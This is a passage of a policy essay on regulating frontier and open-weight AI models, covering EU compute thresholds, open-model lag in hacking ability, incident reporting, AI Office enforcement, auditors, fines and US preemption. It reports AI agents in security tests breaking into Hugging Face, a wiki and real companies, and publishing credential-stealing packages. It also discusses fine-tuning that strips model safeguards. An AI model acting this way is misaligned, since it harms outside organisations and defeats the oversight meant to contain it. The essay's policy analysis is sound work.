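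Tests of released models in 2026 suggest that developers are well behind the research. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its hacking tests on two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A joint British and American evaluation found that a third, Kimi K3, helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These results concern hacking, so they do not contradict the biology study. A regulator could reasonably require the developer of an open model to disclose what data it filtered out and how the model performed after outsiders tried to undo the safeguards. Several large developers say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details.

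### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's guidelines again use training compute to determine who is legally responsible for a modified model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

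The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The European Commission (2025) issued the guidelines in July 2025 and does not appear to have changed the one-third figure since.

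For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text, takes 6 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/5,000 of the threshold. The attempt to restore biological knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 per cent of the original training compute. A modifier could therefore make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under this rule.

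The rule still makes sense for its main purpose of sparing thousands of small companies the duties of a model developer. Even a large commercial modification may stay below the threshold. Yeni Şafak reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the base were Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, Anysphere would become a provider only if its own training took more than about 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

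Compute measures how much work went into a change but is a poor guide to what the change did. A second test based on conduct would fill this gap. It could cover anyone who deliberately removes a safeguard against a severe danger and passes the model on. According to Köver, the Union's ban on non-consensual sexual images already has a similar rule. Such a rule would work well against a company that advertises an "uncensored" model but poorly against an anonymous uploader.

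### How far open models lag behind

Even if nobody could enforce a rule on open models, a rule on closed models would achieve something as long as closed models were more capable. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

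AISI looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these tests as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI is less confident in this second comparison because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

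| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for a newer model, GLM-5.3. It is a reason not to assume the gap in hacking will keep shrinking.

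The true gap may be larger than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that standard tests run models in simple set-ups instead of the programming tools that developers train them to use. According to CAISI, the American government's testing centre, GLM-5.2 was significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

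Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into well-defended hospital networks on 1 January, and the law makes its provider vet everyone who uses this ability. If open models are four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability from some point between May and August. The rule on closed models will then have delayed unvetted access by four to seven months.

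This is short compared with the timetables in the FRONTIER Act. An open model might match the closed one before a new compute threshold could apply (180 days) or before the first two emergency orders expired (135 days). Compute thresholds may not cover the open model at all, because Epoch AI's estimates for several leading open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are below 10^25.

A lag of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it. AISI calls it a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. But software companies need to deliver the repairs to users quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A few months help much less against some other dangers, because no repair can make people immune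 to a new virus.

As with a national pause, a rule can also change the lag between closed and open models. A two-month delay to closed models would cut a four-month lead to two, unless open developers depend on distilling those models and slow down too. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warns against assuming that open models will soon match it.

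### Hosting sites, app stores and computing services

Once the weights are public, a regulator can still make rules for the companies that help people find, install and run them.

Hosting sites store model weights for download. An authority could order a site to remove a model, and the site could refuse to carry versions whose descriptions advertise the removal of safeguards. Removal works best in the first hours, before many people have made copies, because anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere under another name. Later removal would still reduce casual use, because most people will not search obscure websites for a file of several hundred gigabytes that might contain malware.

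**App stores** matter most for users without technical skill, who will probably look for an app instead of setting up an image model on a computer. On 2 December 2026, the day the Union's ban on "nudification" apps began to apply, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission asked what they had done to stop such apps from spreading, whether they had assessed the risks, and how they prevented users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

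The Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act. They require each company to account for its own conduct, but do not order it to remove anything. Questioning the companies matters because the people behind an app may be anonymous or live abroad, while Apple and Google are easy to find. Including a search engine was also sensible, since many of these tools are websites, which don't need an app store.

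**Computing services** are a control point because the largest models need expensive machines. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100 processors. Compressed to a quarter of that size, the model would still need about seven. Few individuals own such equipment, so most people who want to use the model at full speed have to rent machines or pay somebody to run the model for them.

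A computing company has much more control when it runs an open model for its customers than when it only rents out machines. If it runs the model, it can identify customers, limit their requests, check what they send and close their accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, but that controls in the platform around it can remain. A company that only rents out machines may know who the customer is and how many processors are busy, but not what the model is doing. It could find out by inspecting the customer's work, but this would be a serious intrusion on hospitals and law firms that rent machines for confidential work.

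Researchers have long proposed that computing companies verify the identity of customers who train large models. Ansari points out that this is harder when people are only using a model. A customer who trains a model signs up for a long, expensive job, whereas users send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Companies can realistically verify the account holder, but they can't investigate every request.

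If American companies had to vet customers, some customers would also switch to hosts in countries without such a rule. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observes that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer an open model.

Controls on computing services also become less effective as models become more efficient. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card caught up with the best models within a year. If an ability reaches large open models after four to seven months and home computers after twelve, these controls add five to eight months of partial protection. After that, people can use the ability without any company noticing.

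### Benefits of open weights and limits on their release

The surest way to keep control of a dangerous model is not to publish it. A government can enforce this against a known developer in its territory, because the developer holds all the copies until publication. The loss of control that follows publication is therefore, if anything, a reason to restrict release rather than an objection to doing so, but such a restriction has real drawbacks.

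With an open model, a hospital can keep patients' data on its own machines, and a company can adapt the model and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Customers who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 had no such assurance. Open weights also let outside researchers study how a model works, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research.

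Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but filters on hosted models blocked this legitimate work. It used a Chinese open model on its own systems instead, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. But a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

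Businesses have lobbied hard over restrictions on open models. In a July letter described in The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, 25 companies and other organisations argued that open models strengthen competition and let more people find flaws. Many of the signatories make money from open models. Companies that sell closed models also have a commercial interest. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing The New York Times, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. A survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, cited by the Atlantic Council, is better evidence that open models are useful. Nearly half of the founders who responded used them in their products.

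The case for restricting release is strongest for the first open model with a severely dangerous ability. If an equally capable open model is already available, blocking another protects almost nobody and still deprives users of its benefits. A regulator could therefore leave most releases alone and examine only models more capable than those people can already download. Tests for these models should be stricter than for closed ones, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. Testers should assume users will switch off every removable safeguard, and should try to restore any knowledge the developer claims to have filtered out.

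If a model fails, its developer could first offer it through a hosted service, then publish the weights once defenders had fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. The Manhattan Institute proposes a related deal. Laboratories would get legal protection to cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Delaying release helps more against hacking than against biological threats, for the same reason that the lag does.

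National limits on release currently have a large gap because the leading open models come from China. In July, the White House was reported to favour banning particular Chinese models rather than all of them. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model run on an American company's own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Officials could enforce a ban against large American companies and hosts, but they would struggle to find private copies, and developers in China could keep publishing.

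The two House committee chairmen proposed a narrower restriction in November, which would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and government contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Officials know who runs these systems and can inspect them, so they could enforce the rule even though the weights are public. The rule would protect an electricity grid from hidden flaws in a model its operator uses, but not from an attacker using the same model.

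## Detecting breaches and penalising them

To enforce a rule, a regulator must know which company is responsible for a model, learn that the company broke the rule, prove it, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. The main test of this so far is the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and no formal decision or fine against a model provider had been reported by early December.

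### What Scherer expected in 2016

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer set out the difficulties in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Before any harm occurs, officials may be unable to find the developers, since people could build AI with little visible equipment, in many places, from components that different groups had made independently. Officials may also be unable to tell how a finished system works. After harm occurs, victims may struggle to hold anyone liable, because the designers could not have foreseen what the system would do or nobody could control it any longer.

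The developer of a frontier model is now fairly easy to find, because training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Scherer's description still fits people who modify open-weight models, and his point about components fits agents, whose parts often come from several companies. He was also right about opacity, since even a developer cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour by examining its weights.

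His argument about foresight has held up less well. After the Hugging Face breach, no leading developer could plausibly say it did not foresee that an agent in a hacking test might attack an outside company. But it can still be unclear who should pay. The AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit, quoted in ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*, warns that liability might fall on either the developer or the organisation using the agent. Four members of the European Parliament from different political groups have asked the Commission for a law on AI liability so that victims are compensated. A fine would not help victims, because the money goes to public funds.

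Getting evidence of a breach is the harder problem today, because the developer holds the logs, test results and weights. Officials depend on the developer, or on somebody with access to its records, to find out what happened.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds it uncertain whether the Act required OpenAI to do so.

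The Act's definition of a serious incident dates from before the negotiators added rules for models. It covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody was hurt in July, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure. Nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which here appears to mean physical objects. The agents did no physical damage, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

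The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

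It is also doubtful whether the Act covered the models involved, because one was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the test had started but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act. On its reading, OpenAI then had to report on the prototype too, because the prototype was the main attacker and a report that left it out would hardly contain the "relevant information".

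This interpretation suits the purpose of incident reporting but would be a risky basis for a fine. Judges generally expect a law that carries penalties to make clear what it punishes. The AI Office would have to persuade them to accept either an unusual meaning of "property" or the Commission's own guideline. The argument about Sol would also not help in a case involving only unreleased models.

A Commission official has suggested a way round this. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the Union's market. That would cover the July breach, but a duty that begins when the model escapes cannot have required the company to build a stronger sandbox beforehand.

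Courts may well have to settle the question, because such incidents keep happening. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed login details that it treated as within the test's scope.

### Incidents that nobody reports

OpenAI apparently did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' login details. The company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason.

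A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has filed an incident report about the wiki its agents hijacked, but outside researchers had discovered the hijacking. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

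California's rules have similar gaps, and Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend changes. A developer currently has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and the law does not let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation.

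LawAI proposes that California require developers to report specific events, even if no one is harmed. These would include the theft of unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. Developers can recognise such events more easily than they can judge whether an incident "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting them by failing to look. The state could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence for five years.

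More reports would help only if somebody read them. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent ignored an instruction would produce thousands of trivial reports, making the serious ones hard to find. The events on LawAI's list are rare enough to investigate individually, at least for now, but LawAI also proposes including near misses, which would need to be defined narrowly.

Companies might also report more if doing so carried less risk. Aviation authorities shield people from sanctions when they report certain safety problems, and LawAI suggests a similar "safe harbour" for AI. But full protection would let a company escape punishment for a reckless test by reporting it. The Code of Practice already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could go further by reducing fines for companies that report promptly and treating concealment as a serious breach in itself.

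### The AI Office's first four months

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office require documents and information from a provider without waiting for reports. The Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by October the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, including several Chinese ones, about copyright as well as safety.

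OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' attacks on other organisations. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

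The value of written answers depends on the quality of the company's records and its willingness to share them. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the Union to be able to verify claims about, for example, how much computing a provider used or how a model performed in tests.

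Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Examiners using the ordinary commercial service would see only how the finished product behaves with its filters on. To investigate an incident like the July breach, they would need access to the model without those filters and to the records of the original test, including logs that the agents could not have altered.

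The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough for a focused inquiry, since METR investigated part of the July breach with three people in six days at OpenAI. Supervising more than 30 companies closely would probably be harder, because the unit has little more than one person for each. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Money alone would not solve the problem, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

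The lack of fines so far does not show that the Office is failing. The Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case within months but fined nobody in the first year. It began investigating Meta over fraudulent advertisements in April 2024 and published preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta can still defend itself before the final decision. If an AI case took the same 32 months, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

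### Whistleblowers and complaints

Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out or what its managers do not know. In May 2026, for example, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' activity online, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. It has also opened a complaints tool for the public and another for businesses that build on somebody else's model. These businesses can easily tell whether the documentation they receive is adequate, but they know little about how the provider trains and tests its models.

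In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025. A broader discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would protect employees and contractors who report "AI violations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft defines these as violations of federal law or regulations on AI. An engineer who reported a dangerous but legal test would therefore not be protected, and there are few federal rules on AI to violate. The protection would be much more useful if it also covered honest warnings of serious danger.

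Legal protection for whistleblowers has practical limits too. If only five people knew about a dangerous test, the company may guess who reported it. A single employee may also see only part of a problem, so a tip will rarely prove a breach. Officials should treat it as a reason to request records.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

An *audit* gives an outsider regular access, even when there has been no incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires a third-party audit every year, unlike California's and New York's laws. In June, DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign the bill soon, and the Office of Rep. Trahan later listed it among existing state statutes.

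The pending FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether each large developer had complied with its own safety framework and the Act's requirements. The developer would publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials and to state attorneys general who asked to take part. The audit would mostly check whether a company had kept commitments it wrote itself, although the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

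For very large developers, a licensed *independent verification organisation* would judge whether the safeguards were good enough and whether the developer followed them. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

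The 72 hours would start only once the verifier had determined that a risk was imminent. A verifier could spend three weeks deciding and still meet the deadline. The bill should also require an early warning when a verifier has serious evidence but has not reached a conclusion.

The standard is vague. Safeguards would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh better software against, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 50 people. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic one.

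A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can act on this preference. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised this conflict of interest at a debate in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The problem could be acute for AI because auditors would have so few customers. If five companies needed verification and three verifiers had licences, losing one client might cost a verifier half its income.

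There is good evidence from pollution control that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI safety is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor's work would be harder to check, but random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy.

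Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier. The Under Secretary would license and oversee the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether they were independent of the industry. The threat of losing its licence would help deter a verifier from dishonesty, but would do less to stop it from giving its main client the benefit of every doubt.

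Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, argued in the same debate that legislators must first define what an audit measures. He has a point, because an auditor without a clear standard can do little more than check paperwork. However, auditors could start with what they can already measure, such as whether a company investigates severe alerts on time or knows everywhere a model is running.

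The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, so the government could not punish a company for openly abandoning it. An auditor might still persuade a board to act, and a company that falsely told customers or investors it was keeping its promises might break other laws.

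### How large is a fine?

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50M | €1.5M | €15M | 30% |
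| €500M | €15M | €15M | 3% |
| €20B | €600M | €600M | 3% |

OpenAI's maximum fine would be just under €400 million on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is itself a breach. Article 101 as adopted in 2024 applies the same 3 per cent maximum to such refusals, although Christoph gives a lower figure of 1 per cent. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent and the GDPR up to 4 per cent.

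Whether a fine deters a company also depends on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the AI Office learns of half of all breaches and can prove a third of those. The chance that a breach leads to a fine is then one in six. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the expected penalty is at most:

1/6 × €600 million = €100 million

A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever doing so was worth more than €100 million, and a head start over a competitor could easily be worth that. Doubling the share of breaches the Office discovers would deter the company as much as doubling the fine. Hiring more investigators may therefore be a better use of political effort than raising the maximum fine.

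The power to restrict or withdraw a model is a greater threat than the fine. If the same company earned a quarter of its revenue in the Union, about €14 million a day, a complete withdrawal of its services would cost it more revenue than the maximum fine after 44 days. But withdrawal would also hurt customers, which makes officials reluctant to use the power. ZDFheute reports that the EU is not currently considering such a step.

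The FRONTIER Act would base the maximum fine on how long a breach lasts instead of on the company's size. Breaches of its reporting and verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and could afford the fine for a long time, whereas a young company in the lowest tier could not.

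### Companies outside the Union

The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company has its headquarters. Providers based outside the Union must appoint a representative there, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. This gives officials a contact, but it doesn't give them access to the provider's records or bank accounts.

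A large American company will probably answer because it could lose its European customers, but a developer that publishes weights from China and sells nothing in Europe has much less reason to.

Foreign governments can also hinder enforcement. The Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests the most important models itself, but it waited months for access because the United States had briefly halted exports, according to ZDFheute. A European official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. Another said that the Union's dependence on the United States influences how it enforces the Act. Independence from the companies is therefore not enough if the Commission fears retaliation from their government.

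Enforcement inside the Union is uneven as well. National authorities supervise most companies that build or use high-risk systems based on someone else's model, such as a supermarket chain with a recruitment tool. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which authority would act as their contact point was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

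### State laws and a federal standard

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject (*preemption*). This matters for AI because the binding American duties to report incidents and undergo audits come from the states.

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws were "onerous". The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel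 a state law in this way.

The pressure has worked in some places without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

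The White House argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A model trained in Texas serves customers everywhere, so one large state can in effect set rules for the whole country. Companies also complain about the cost of following different state laws. Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue, projected from the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

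The complaint about cost is reasonable for a small business that must follow several conflicting rules on age checks. It is much weaker for the large frontier developers with the heaviest duties under state law, because New York has already copied much of California's format.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, is narrower but has no time limit. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.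 States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

The word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive, but Rep. Trahan's office said in its original summary that the clause targeted laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If courts agreed, Illinois would lose its audits. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules, which would partly make up for the loss.

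On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, published a plan to make it a minimum standard instead, overriding only state laws that offer weaker protection. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the new text.

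A federal minimum standard is the better choice while nobody knows which rules work, because states can try stricter ones and Congress can copy those that succeed. But it will cause disputes about which law is stricter. Suppose federal law required a report on every loss of control within 15 days, and a state required one within 72 hours but only if somebody was hurt. The state law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the laws to be compared duty by duty, so that a developer would report a loss of control within 72 hours if it hurt somebody and within 15 days otherwise. Congress should also say who makes the comparison, or companies could spend years in court before learning which reports they have to file.
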